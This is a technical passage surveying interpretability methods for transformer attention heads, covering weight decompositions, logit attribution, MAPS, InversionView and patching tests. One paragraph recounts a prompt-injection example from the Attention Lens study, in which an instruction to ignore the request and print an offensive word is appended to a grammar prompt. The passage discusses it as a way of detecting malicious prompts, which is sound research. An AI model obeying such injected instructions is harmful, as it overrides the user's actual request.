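W_Q = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ and W_K = Σ_c′ u′_c′ v′_c′ᵀ

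where v_c is the direction that a component reads from the state and u_c is what it adds to the query. They train the components so that a small number are enough to reproduce the model's output on any text, even if an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. Unlike singular vectors, the components don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. With rotary position encoding, the score becomes

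score_ij = Σ_{c,c′} (v_cᵀx_i) (u_cᵀ R_{j−i} u′_c′) (v′_c′ᵀx_j)

The middle factor measures how strongly two components interact at a given distance. The other two depend on the text.

They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its head 1.1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, largely because of query component 316 and key component 329. Both are necessary on nearly every token, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. Removing query component 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, both in head 1.1 and in the other heads in the same layer that had attended to them. In the tests with individual prompts, removing only the interaction between the two components had the same effect.

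The same query component also interacts with key component 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the". This interaction is strongest at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The query component therefore contributes to two different behaviours, and decoding the query alone could not separate them. Decoding it into tokens would also not show the effect of distance, which comes from the rotation.

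*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small. The method ties each weight component to one feature of the model's states and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model. In head 8.6, removing the interaction between query component 14 and key component 101 largely suppressed the head's usual attention to the repeated name. Franco and Crovella found about six singular directions for the same head. Comparing those directions with this pair of components would show whether the two methods describe the same mechanism.

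Such pairs can be too coarse, as in head 5.5, an induction head. One of its query components responds to names, and one of its key components responds to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the induction pattern. But at a second "John", the head must attend to the token after the earlier "John", not the token after "Mary". A pair that responds to names in general can't make this distinction, so other components must carry the identity of the name. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate this more specific signal.

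They also compared their method with that of Bushnaq and colleagues. A language model was given four texts in which a component was active and one that belonged to another component, and had to pick out the odd one. For components of Qwen-3-8B, it chose correctly 57% of the time with their method and 22% with the other, where guessing would give 20%. This is encouraging for larger models, but the test used an attention output matrix, so it doesn't measure how well either method decomposes the query and key matrices of a model that size.

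### Which method to use

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decoding | The weights and one text | Tokens for a query or a key | Ignores the other vector |
| Vocabulary pairs | Only the weights | Token pairs that the head favours | Leaves out what earlier layers add |
| Singular vectors of the QK matrix | The weights and one text | The directions behind one score | Directions have no labels |
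| Contrastive covariance | Many matched examples | The subspace of a chosen feature | Finds only features chosen in advance |
| Feature attribution | A trained dictionary | Labelled pairs of features | May not reveal the general rule |
| Parameter decomposition | A long training run | Weight components that recur across texts | Some components are too broad |

Decoding the query and key separately takes little compute and needs no training data or matched examples. This makes it suitable for surveying many heads, or for checking a head that should match identical tokens, such as an induction head. But explaining why a head attended to one token and not another requires looking at the query and key together.

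Using the singular vectors of the QK matrix is the easiest next step, because it requires the same weights and stored states as decoding the query and key separately. If the two projections decode to tokens that make sense together, those tokens may be enough to form a hypothesis. If they don't, the match may depend on something that no token expresses, such as a rhyme or a position in a list. A feature dictionary or matched prompts are then more likely to reveal it.

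## Following a value to what the head writes

A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it moves. We can decode a value into tokens in two ways. Applying the pseudoinverse of W_V estimates what the head read from the state it attended to. Applying W_O and then the unembedding shows what the head wrote. The two results usually agree for a head that copies tokens, but they can differ completely for a head that turns one token into another.

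### Reading back and pushing forward

For a value v = W_V x, the two readings are

read back: W_U norm(W_V⁺ v)

pushed forward: W_U W_O v

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "France" at (1, 0, 0), "Paris" at (0, 1, 0) and "wine" at (0, 0, 1), with no normalisation. Let W_V have the rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and let W_O have the columns (0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1). This head reads "France" and "wine", but it turns "France" into "Paris" and writes hardly anything for "wine":

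| State attended to | Value | Read back | Pushed forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0, 0), "France" | (0, 3, 0), "Paris" |
| (1, 0, 1.2) | (2, 3.6) | (1, 0, 1.2), "wine" | (0, 3, 0.36), "Paris" |

In the first row, both readings are correct but describe different things. In the second row, reading back ranks "wine" first, although "wine" has almost no effect on what the head writes.

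Pushing forward needs no truncation threshold. Unlike a truncated pseudoinverse reading, it also doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside the head.

The choice between reading a value back and pushing it forward matters at the last step of Maltoni and Ferrara's puzzles, where the model has to write 1 or 0 and neither digit appears in the prompt. Reading the value back would probably give letters or symbols from the prompt. Pushing it forward would show whether the head raises 1 above 0.

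### Direct logit attribution for one head

Direct logit attribution turns the forward reading into a measurement. It calculates how much one head adds to each token's logit at position i:

1. Run the model on a text. Store the head's attention weights and values, and the standard deviation s_i of the final state at position i.
2. Compute what the head writes, o_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. Subtract the mean of o_i, divide by s_i and multiply by the gain γ of the final normalisation.
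4. Multiply the result by W_U.

In one formula, the head's contribution is

W_U ( γ ⊙ (o_i − mean(o_i)) / s_i )

The third step divides the head's output by the standard deviation of the final state, so the contributions of the embedding, all the heads, the MLPs and the biases add up exactly to the model's logits. Dividing by the standard deviation of the head's own output would make a head that writes almost nothing look as strong as one that dominates the state.

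If the head in the example puts 80% of its attention on "France" and the final scale is 4, it adds 0.8 × 3 / 4 = 0.6 to the logit of "Paris". The odds of "Paris" relative to a token the head doesn't affect then rise by a factor of about 1.8. Every step is linear once s_i is fixed, so one can also split the 0.6 by position to see which attended tokens it came from.

### Heads that write for other heads

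A head may write something that only a later layer uses. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) argue in *InversionView* that direct logit attribution suits only components that affect the output directly. A later component can read information that the projection into the vocabulary doesn't show.

In the induction mechanism, for example, the first head writes a copy of A at the position of B, and the induction head later uses that copy to find the position. Direct logit attribution at B's position measures the first head's effect on predicting the token after B, where raising A's logit doesn't help. At the second A, where the model has to predict B, the first head's earlier write has no direct effect, so the method attributes none of the prediction to that head.

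Other writes are hard to see at any position. A head can write to the dark directions, which barely affect the logits through W_U, or write positional information that no token in the vocabulary expresses. A later layer can also erase what a head wrote. The sum of the contributions stays exact because the later layer's contribution is negative, but the head still appears to support a token that it didn't help in the end.

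A small contribution to the logits therefore doesn't show that a head is unimportant. Finding out whether later heads use what it writes requires intervening on the connections between it and those heads.

### A trained readout for each head

In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) suspected that W_U is the wrong matrix for decoding a head's output, because the model's training fits it only to final states. They replaced it with a new matrix for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Each matrix turns the 768 numbers that a head writes into a score for every token. They trained each matrix to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the model's final output.

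The method needs many parameters and a lot of compute. Each matrix has about 38 million parameters, so all 144 have about 5.5 billion, over 30 times as many as the model itself. Training the 12 matrices for one layer took about 1,200 GPU hours, or roughly 14,400 for the whole model, far more than a set of tuned lenses needs.

In one example, Sakarvadia and colleagues asked the model to correct the grammar of a short sentence. The top tokens for head 8 in layer 9 were mostly punctuation and common words such as "and", "a" and "in". When they added an instruction to ignore the request and print "Nazi", the top tokens included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". They suggest that such readings could help detect malicious prompts. But the added text contains the word "Nazi", so the head might produce the same tokens for a harmless sentence about history. Testing this would require prompts that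 contain the word but no attack.

Like the tuned lens, these matrices may rely on information that the model doesn't use. If the head's output is uninformative, the best prediction of the final output is a list of common tokens, which is what the ordinary grammar prompt produced. Sakarvadia and colleagues propose training the matrices for relevance to the input instead. They judged by inspecting examples that their readings were richer than those from W_U, and left quantitative and causal tests to future work. Until someone runs those tests, direct logit attribution is the better first choice because its numbers have an exact meaning.

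### Singular vectors of the OV matrix

The OV matrix shows what a head could write, without running the model on any text. Its SVD splits it into pairs of directions:

W_O W_V = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

When the attended state contains v_k, the head writes u_k, scaled by σ_k. Both vectors have the same dimension as a state, so W_U can decode either into tokens.

Two researchers tried this on GPT-2 medium in an internet forum post, decoding one direction from each pair. In one head of layer 22, each direction gave words about a different topic: writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in the same layer covered unrelated topics, and one of its directions gave words for fire with one sign and words for ice with the other. The direction with the largest singular value usually gave only very common words. Random matrices produced no recognisable topics. The results for attention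 heads rest on examples, because the researchers counted interpretable directions systematically only for MLP matrices.

Commenters raised several objections. One concerns singular values that are nearly equal. Suppose an OV matrix copies "cat" with strength 2.00 and "dog" with strength 1.99:

| | from "cat" | from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| to "cat" | 2.00 | 0 |
| to "dog" | 0 | 1.99 |

The first singular vector is purely "cat". If both zeros change to 0.01, the head behaves almost identically, but its first singular vector becomes about 0.85 "cat" + 0.53 "dog". When singular values are close, only the subspace spanned by their singular vectors is stable. The researchers replied that the singular values in their example were reasonably well separated, and that a badly scaled plot had made them look equal.

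A second objection is that the SVD of a 64-dimensional head returns at most 64 directions, but the head may handle more than 64 features in overlapping directions. The researchers agreed, but suggested that a singular vector might still capture an average of related features.

Another commenter pointed out that the SVD of a table of word counts per document also gives interpretable topics, so coherent word lists may reflect only which words occur together in text, not what the head does with them. An experiment in the original post partly addresses this objection. Removing the "fire" direction lowered the probability of "fire" on a suitable prompt more than removing other directions did, and removing the "ice" direction raised it. But removing a direction from a single head rarely changed the model's behaviour.

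### From token pairs to a head's function

A list of what a head writes also leaves out which input leads to which output. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, make this criticism of the singular-vector approach. Their method, MAPS, uses the matrix

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

whose entry for a source token s and a target token t is the score that the head would give t if it attended to the bare embedding of s. To test whether a head performs a known operation, such as naming a country's capital:

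1. Collect pairs of single tokens that express the relation, such as "France" and "Paris".
2. For each source token, list the k tokens with the highest scores in M.
3. Compute the share of pairs whose target is on the list.

Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations, and to 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if the share was at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. Reversing the signs of the scores identifies heads that suppress the target instead.

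They applied the method to 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama 3.1 70B. As a first check, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and unembedded each head's actual output at the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with these results at 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names. For a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head attended only to the word itself, and 0.36 with normal attention. Both sides of the comparison use W_U, so a high correlation shows that the head writes the target, but not that the model uses it.

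The second check tested this by setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. In Pythia 12B, accuracy changed as follows:

| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

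Removing the heads for capitals barely changed accuracy on other tasks, which went from 0.89 to 0.90. Removing the heads for comparatives lowered it from 0.92 to 0.63. The experiment removed up to 150 heads at once, so it supports the ranking as a whole but doesn't show that each head matters.

MAPS can also look for functions that nobody has specified. It measures how much the head lengthens or shortens each token's embedding,

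‖W_O W_V e_s‖ / ‖e_s‖

and takes the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and the five top targets of each. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then looks for a pattern in the list. It found one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. The share of heads with a pattern was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers but only 20% to 60% in the early and last ones.

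The weakness in early layers may arise because those heads write features that no token expresses. Heads in later layers never attend to bare embeddings, because earlier layers have already changed the states. Elhelo and Geva found that the scores still carried over to multi-token names, with correlations similar to or higher than those for single tokens in 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation. M also leaves out the queries and keys, so it can't show when the head would attend to a country.

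### Several functions in one head

Many heads in the MAPS study implemented more than one relation. Among heads with at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl had relations from different categories, such as language and factual knowledge, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. When such a head writes a vector, the top decoded token may reflect only one of the functions that were active.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, separate these functions along singular directions. They first append a 1 to the state and add a column for the biases to the OV matrix, so that the SVD covers everything the head writes. In GPT-2 small, this raises the matrix's rank from 64 to 65. If x̃_i is the attention-weighted average of the states with the 1 appended, the head writes

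o_i = Σ_k σ_k (v_kᵀ x̃_i) u_k

One can unembed each of these terms separately, not only their sum. To find which terms matter, Ahmad and colleagues gave every direction in the attention matrices and MLPs a weight between 0 and 1. They trained the weights to keep the output close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible. Where a weight in an OV matrix was below 1, they filled in the missing part with the activation from a slightly altered prompt, because zeroing it would have given later layers states they don't normally receive.

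Switching off 91% of the directions lowered accuracy on the task with Mary and John from 0.79 to 0.70, and the reduced model gave the same answer as the original in 77% of cases. On a task with gendered pronouns, the two models agreed in 86% of cases with 97% of the directions switched off. On a third task, which asks for a number greater than a given one, they agreed in only 33% of cases, although the KL divergence was about the same as on the first task. Two models can therefore have similar output distributions but different top tokens.

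The selected directions reproduced the model's output better than an equal number with the largest singular values. The truncated pseudoinverse may therefore not keep the most useful directions, since it chooses them by singular value alone. But the experiment used the combined QK and OV matrices and tested next-token predictions, so the best directions for decoding a value may be different.

Ahmad and colleagues' most detailed example is head 9.6, which helps copy names to the output. One direction separates names from words for actions, another responds to names in general, and a third picks out the first token of the text. All three belong to the QK matrix, so they describe where the head attends rather than what it writes. Their evidence for separate functions in what heads write comes from the pronoun task, where they found OV directions that favour "he" or "she", with strengths that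 depend on the context. Replacing each strength with its average from the opposite context and amplifying the direction reversed nearly all of the model's predictions. The reversal was nearly complete only with strong amplification, so it shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but not that they normally do.

### Asking which inputs give the same vector

All these methods end with a list of tokens. InversionView, the method of Huang and colleagues, ends with a set of texts. If a vector records only that the subject of a sentence is John, then changing the rest of the sentence should hardly change the vector. For a vector z, the method looks for the set

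{ texts t : D(f(t), z) ≤ ε }

where f(t) is the vector that the model produces at the same point for the text t, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold. The information in z is whatever these texts have in common:

1. Run the model on many relevant texts and store the vectors.
2. Train a second model, the decoder, to reconstruct each text from its vector.
3. Give the decoder the vector z and generate many candidate texts, with added noise for variety.
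4. Run the original model on the candidates and measure their distances from z.
5. Compare the texts inside the threshold with those outside it.

The fourth step protects against a decoder that invents content, because the original model has processed every text in the set. The decoder may still miss some kinds of text. If it only generates sentences about John at work, the vector will seem to encode the workplace too. Huang and colleagues therefore also write texts that contradict their hypothesis and check that these fall outside the threshold.

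They demonstrated the method on a two-layer model that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. After the first layer's MLP, the vector at the letter to be counted encoded both the letter and its count. If "g" occurred three times, only strings with three of the letter "g" were inside the threshold. In the second layer, the head copied information from this position to the colon that precedes the answer. Strings with three of the letter "c" or "m" were then also inside the threshold, because the head had copied the count but little information about the letter. A list of top tokens could include "3", but you couldn't tell from it that the letter had become interchangeable.

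In a model that adds three-digit numbers, one head usually recorded the two tens digits separately. When they added up to 9, it recorded only the sum, so 7 + 2 and 5 + 4 gave nearly the same vector. A carry from the ones digits changes the hundreds digit only when the tens digits add up to 9. No token means "two digits that add up to 9", but the pattern is easy to see in a list of sums.

Huang and colleagues also examined the 26 heads that earlier research had linked to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Their readings matched the earlier account for 23 of them. In the set for head 9.9, the same name was the correct answer in every text. For some of the heads that stop later heads from copying the subject, the subject first appeared at the same position in all the texts. Direct logit attribution would miss this positional information, because the information has no token of its own and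 other heads use it.

The result depends on the distance measure and the threshold ε, which Huang and colleagues adjusted until the texts showed coherent concepts. As with the truncation threshold, adjusting ε this way can favour the expected answer. The distance measure also weights all coordinates equally. The vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) differ by just under 10% of their length, so a threshold of 0.1 counts them as the same, even if a later head uses only the second coordinate. The largest model Huang and colleagues tested was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Training a decoder for this method is still worthwhile when a single value's decoded tokens make no sense, provided one can generate suitable texts.

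### Do values in deep layers need context?

A value can carry information about its own token and about the surrounding text. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, tested whether models benefit from the second kind. They trained models from scratch in which some layers computed values from the token's embedding alone, while queries and keys still used the full state. In a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, they measured these losses (lower is better):

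| How the model computes values | Loss in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| From the full state in every layer | 0.854 |
| The same, with a learned scale in the last four layers | 0.858 |
| From the embedding alone in the last four layers, with a learned scale | 0.845 |
| From both in the last four layers, with learned scales | 0.845 |
| First layer's values reused in every layer | 0.872 |

Removing context from the last third of the layers improved the model slightly, and adding it back gave no further gain. Removing it everywhere made the model worse.

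Since a value without context depends only on the token, a model can look it up in a table. He and colleagues built such a model, called Bank of Values, with a separate table for each layer in the last third. At 780 million parameters and equal training compute, it reduced the loss from 0.722 to 0.714 and raised the average score on 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272. The gains are small, and both models are far smaller than current commercial ones.

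Decoding would be simple in a model of this kind, because its deep layers have no W_V and the token's identity determines the value. One could multiply every entry in a value table by W_O and W_U once to get a complete list of what each head writes for each token. Unlike the matrix M in MAPS, this list would not rely on an approximation of the state that the head reads.

The study doesn't show that values in ordinary models lack context, since those models compute values from full states and may have learned to use what the states contain. For example, if a model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", a later head could move it from there. A value that depends only on the token "Jordan" can't distinguish the basketball player from the country, so a model with such values would have to move the information in an earlier layer or in some other way.

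The result does suggest a useful baseline for reading deep values. In the puzzle model, the value at the last letter of a rule decoded to that letter and not to the copy from another position. If deep values mostly carry their own token, such a reading is what one should expect by default. To see whether a particular value contains more, one can compute the value that the token's embedding would produce by itself,

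v⁰_j = W_V norm(e_j)

and compare it with the actual value v_j. If the two are nearly parallel, decoding v_j mainly identifies the token at position j, which the reader already knows. If they differ, pushing the difference forward as W_U W_O (v_j − v⁰_j) shows which tokens the context has raised or lowered in what the head writes.

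## Testing a decoded reading by intervening on the model

A decoded token is a hypothesis about how the model uses a vector. If a query decodes to A because the head uses it to find A, replacing A with another letter in the query should change where the head attends. To test this with activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text, replaces an internal vector with the one from another text, and measures what changes in the rest of the run. *Beyond the Training Horizon* calls the run that receives the vector the recipient and the other run the donor. Its standard is that the patched model should give the specific answer the donor's vector implies. A patch that only makes the original answer less likely may just have damaged the model.

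Patching a whole state is a blunt way to test a query. The same state also supplies the key and value at its position, and it continues along the residual stream to the output. Path patching changes one connection and leaves the others alone. To test a query, one changes only what W_Q receives:

q̃_i = W_Q (x_i + δ)

k_i = W_K x_i

v_i = W_V x_i

Here δ is the donor's state minus the recipient's state, both after the layer's normalisation. Because W_Q is linear, adding W_Qδ to the query has the same effect as adding δ to the query's input, which helps if the software doesn't give separate access to the query, key and value inputs.

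### From a reading to a test

1. Write down the prediction before running anything. It should name the head, the position, the token to exchange, the place where attention should go and the token the model should output.
2. Choose a donor text that differs from the recipient only in the token to exchange. Store the state at the same layer and position in both runs.
3. Add the difference to the input of W_Q, W_K or W_V, and to nothing else.
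4. Measure the attention and the output separately. A query can be right about where the head looks even if the value reading is wrong.
5. Repeat the patch with random directions of equal size.
6. Repeat the whole test on many texts, and report how often the predicted token comes first.

For the output, a convenient measure is the logit of the predicted token minus the logit of the original one. If D is this difference, then

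share moved = (D_patched − D_recipient) / (D_donor − D_recipient)

With −8 in the recipient, 8 in the donor and 4 after the patch, the share is 12/16, or 75%.

In the fifth step, W_Q may amplify δ much more than a random vector of equal size, in which case the random patch would barely change the query. Rescaling each random vector so that it changes the query by the same length as δ does gives a stricter comparison.

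### A proposed test on the deduction model

Maltoni and Ferrara describe their own techniques as passive inspection and report no interventions. Their puzzle model would suit this kind of test, since every reading implies a definite next letter. What follows is a proposal, and the outcomes are predictions. The prompt is again

C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E | A>F

and the model has just written "A>", so it must now write B. According to the decoded vectors, the query at the generated ">" contains A, the key at the last letter of A>B contains A, and the value there contains B.

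The query can be tested with a donor run that has the same prompt but D in place of the generated A, so that the text ends in "D>". The difference between the two runs' states at ">" is added to the input of W_Q. If the reading is correct, attention should move from the last letter of A>B to the last letter of D>E, and the model should write E. Replacing A with B, C or E should likewise make the model write C, D or F, respectively. No rule starts with F, so replacing A with F should reduce attention to the old position without moving it to any particular new one.

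Subtracting A's embedding and adding D's could fail just because the letter at ">" is a copy, which may point in a somewhat different direction from an original letter.

We can test the value by replacing the input to W_V at the last letter of A>B with the corresponding input from a donor prompt that contains A>K instead. The model should then write K, which it could only have got from the patched value, because K appears nowhere in the recipient's text. The head computes attention without the values, so any change in that layer's attention would point to a bug in the code. The measurement should stop after this letter, because the model would next look for a rule that starts with K and find none.

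The state at the last letter of A>B holds both a copied A and an original B. Exchanging each letter in each input tests whether the head really separates their roles:

| Letter exchanged | In the input to W_K | In the input to W_V |
|---|---|---|
| Copied A becomes D | Attention to this position falls | Output stays B |
| Original B becomes K | Attention stays the same | Output becomes K |

These tests would be most valuable for the keys, where decoding with almost any 110 of the 128 dimensions could have returned the copied letter. Lowering the attention to one position would still be weak evidence, because many kinds of damage could lower it. Exchanging the copied letters between the last positions of A>B and D>E gives a more specific prediction. The key at E would then contain A, so the original query should make the head attend to E, and the model should output E.

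The same approach can settle an open question, whether the head matches a comma as well as the letter. When the model chains rules, it has to find a B at the start of a rule and ignore the B at the end of A>B. Maltoni and Ferrara noticed that the second-ranked token at the start of a rule is often a comma, and that the generated position where the search begins also holds a comma. If the head uses the comma, removing the comma's part from the query's input should shift some attention to the wrong B. A comma copied from the previous position can't be the only cue, since the first rule of the prompt has no comma before it.

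The final decision offers a further test. The first layer has copied the F from the query A>F to the last "-", where the logit lens ranks it only third. If the head compares this F with the generated chain, replacing F with K in the input to W_Q should change the answer from 1 to 0.

### Removing the kept and the discarded directions

Swapping letters tests what the query contains. Whether the truncated pseudoinverse kept the right part of it is a separate matter. Let P be the projection onto the kept subspace and x̄ the average state at that position over many puzzles. One can remove either part of what is specific to the current puzzle:

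without the kept part: x − P(x − x̄)

without the discarded part: x − (I − P)(x − x̄)

Subtracting the average before removing either part leaves in place whatever all puzzles share, such as the position vector. If the truncation kept what the head uses, removing the kept part should disrupt attention, but removing the discarded part should not.

The attention score may depend on directions that truncation discards from W_Q. At thresholds of 0.75 to 0.85, these directions account for 15% to 25% of the matrix's summed singular values, and a small singular value can matter if the key is large along the matching output direction. In the four-token example, with a threshold of 0.75 and the key (0, 0, 1, 0), the query decodes to B, but removing the kept directions would leave the score at 1.2, while removing the discarded ones would reduce it to zero.

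Attention weights alone can hide a contribution from the discarded directions. Suppose a matching letter adds 10 to a position's score, 8 through the kept directions and 2 through the discarded ones. Patching D into only the kept part gives the last letter of D>E a score of 8 and the last letter of A>B a score of 2, so nearly all attention moves. Patching D into only the discarded part reverses the scores, and the old position still gets 99.8% of the attention. The discarded directions then seem to have no effect, although they supply a fifth of the score. One should record the scores before the softmax and compare both removals with removing random subspaces of the same dimension.

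### Causal basis extraction for the tuned lens

Three published studies show how tests of this kind turn out in practice. Belrose and colleagues wanted to know whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions in a state as the model does. They measured how strongly a function f depends on a direction v:

influence(v) = average of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x without v) )

"Without v" means that the state's component along v is set to its average over the dataset. Their method, causal basis extraction, then works as follows:

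1. With the tuned lens as f, search for the direction with the greatest influence.
2. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found.
3. Remove each direction from the model's own states, at all positions at once, and measure how much the model's final output changes.
4. Compare the influence on the lens with the influence on the model.

The search ran on 131,072 tokens. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. If the lens relied on information the model ignored, some directions would have a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model, but none did. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. The search picks directions by their influence on the lens, so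 it isn't designed to find ones that influence only the model.

The lens and the model can depend equally on a direction and still respond differently when it is removed. The removal might raise the probability of "dog" in the lens's output and of "cat" in the model's. Belrose and colleagues therefore also compared how the two outputs changed. They replaced the part of a state that lay in the lens's ten most influential directions with the corresponding part of a state from another text. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log-probabilities, giving more weight to tokens that were likely under the model. In Pythia 160M, the similarity rose towards the later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

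The same procedure could test a decoded query, with the pseudoinverse reading as f. If removing the directions that most affect the decoded token leaves the head's attention scores unchanged, the token doesn't describe what determines where the head attends.

### Editing the channels between heads in GPT-2

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used the weights to look for the directions through which one head influences another. They studied GPT-2 small on the prompts about Mary and John, where four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) keep head 9.9 from attending to the repeated name "John", so that it copies "Mary".

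One can predict which heads interact by multiplying the OV matrix of the earlier head by the QK matrix of the later one and dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. For whole heads, this score was mostly noise. Merullo and colleagues then used the SVD to split each earlier head's OV matrix into 64 components, and in most cases one or two stood out. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

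They tested the components by setting one singular value at a time to zero and measuring head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component of a single head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though removing head 7.3's had little effect. Effects this small are to be expected when several heads do the same job and only one of them loses a component.

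Next they bypassed the earlier head's attention and set its output to various points along the component's output direction. They used 200 prompts, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first. For head 8.10, moving the output one way made head 9.9 avoid attending to the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was there. Random heads and other components had no such effect. The direction means something like "first" or "second", so decoding it into tokens would be unlikely to give either name, even though it controls which name the model prefers.

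Patching three such directions between closely matched prompts removed an average of 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. Merullo and colleagues call these results strong. The patch probably brought the names close to a tie in most cases, which is a good reason to report both figures.

They also used the three directions on a harder task, in which the prompt lists some objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. Setting the directions according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The experiment shows that the directions can steer the model, but it is weaker evidence about how the model sets them by itself, because the researchers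 used the correct answer to choose the setting.

The search found no outlier for the keys of induction head 5.5 among the components of head 4.11, which attends to the previous token. The information may travel through many directions at once, in which case patching along one of them would probably have little effect.

### Swapping states in looped transformers

A looped transformer passes its states through the same layers repeatedly. *Beyond the Training Horizon* studies small looped transformers with three layers and states of 256 numbers, trained to follow a chain of relations from entity to entity through a knowledge graph. The training texts contained at most 11 relations. The paper compares the MR-Loop design, which keeps the current entity at a fixed answer marker, with DR-Loop, which passes it along the positions of the relation tokens.

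In MR-Loop, the logit lens correctly decoded the current entity at the answer marker every time on texts with 14 relations. The paper then replaced the marker's state with the state from another example. If the model uses the decoded entity, it should apply the next relation in the original text to the other example's entity. It did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the eleventh and 95.2% at the fourteenth, and it never gave its original answer. These results would be very unlikely if the decoded reading were wrong.

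The paper also found a direction that distinguishes relations the model is about to use from those it has already used. Replacing the fourteenth relation's state with the one it normally reaches two passes after use made the model skip that relation, and accuracy fell to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored accuracy to its normal 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%.

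DR-Loop gives the clearest example of a correct reading that fails the test. The paper took the state of an early entity, either fresh or after five more passes, and placed it at a later position, where the model should apply the next relation to it. The logit lens still decoded the older state to the right entity in 96.9% of cases, but the probability of the expected next entity peaked at 0.038 on average, compared with 0.650 for the fresh state. The paper then took the average difference between fresh and older states and scaled it to a typical length. Adding this vector to the older state raised the probability to 0.698, and subtracting it from the fresh state lowered the probability to 0.031. The logit lens therefore missed the property that determines whether the model can use the entity.

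Similarly, the state at the receiving position already decodes to the right relation with a probability near 1 before the first pass. But in the paper, putting this unprocessed state back at the moment of use lowered the expected next entity's probability from 0.650 to 0.057.

### Two idle directions that produce an effect together

An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way, by producing an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case for patches along a single direction or a small subspace.

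Take a state with two coordinates. The first contains a letter, 1 for A and −1 for D, but no later component reads it. The second has a strong effect on the output, but it is 0 in every ordinary text. The recipient is then (1, 0) and the donor (−1, 0). Patching either coordinate alone does nothing. Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

x̃ = x + v vᵀ(x_donor − x) = (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

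The patch changes the second coordinate to −1, and the output changes. This happens because the patch has transferred a difference from a coordinate that the rest of the model doesn't use to one that normally never varies. The result could be mistaken for evidence that v contains the letter and that the model uses it.

One sign is that the effect disappears when one patches only the part of the direction that the next matrix reads. For a query, this part is W_Q⁺W_Q v, scaled to length one. In the example it is (0, 1), and the donor and recipient have the same value along it, so the patch has no effect. If the second coordinate had also contained the letter, the states would have been (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the effect would have survived. The check matters most in heads with few dimensions. In GPT-2 small, a head's W_Q erases 704 of the 768 dimensions, so a direction found by optimisation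 can easily have a component in the erased part.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. Their objection is a good reason not to discard a direction merely because part of it lies in the null space of the next matrix. The check is still needed, because an effect that depends on changing an otherwise constant coordinate is little evidence of how the model works in ordinary runs.

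Merullo and colleagues mention the illusion and answer it with the size of their effect, but the illusion also produces large effects. Their better defence is that the directions come from the weights of heads that write to them, and that deleting those components also weakens the behaviour. In the deduction model, patching the full difference between two states into W_Q avoids the problem, because W_Q then receives a state the model has produced. Patching only the kept subspace can give W_Q a state the model never produces, so the illusion remains possible.

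### Later layers and redundant copies

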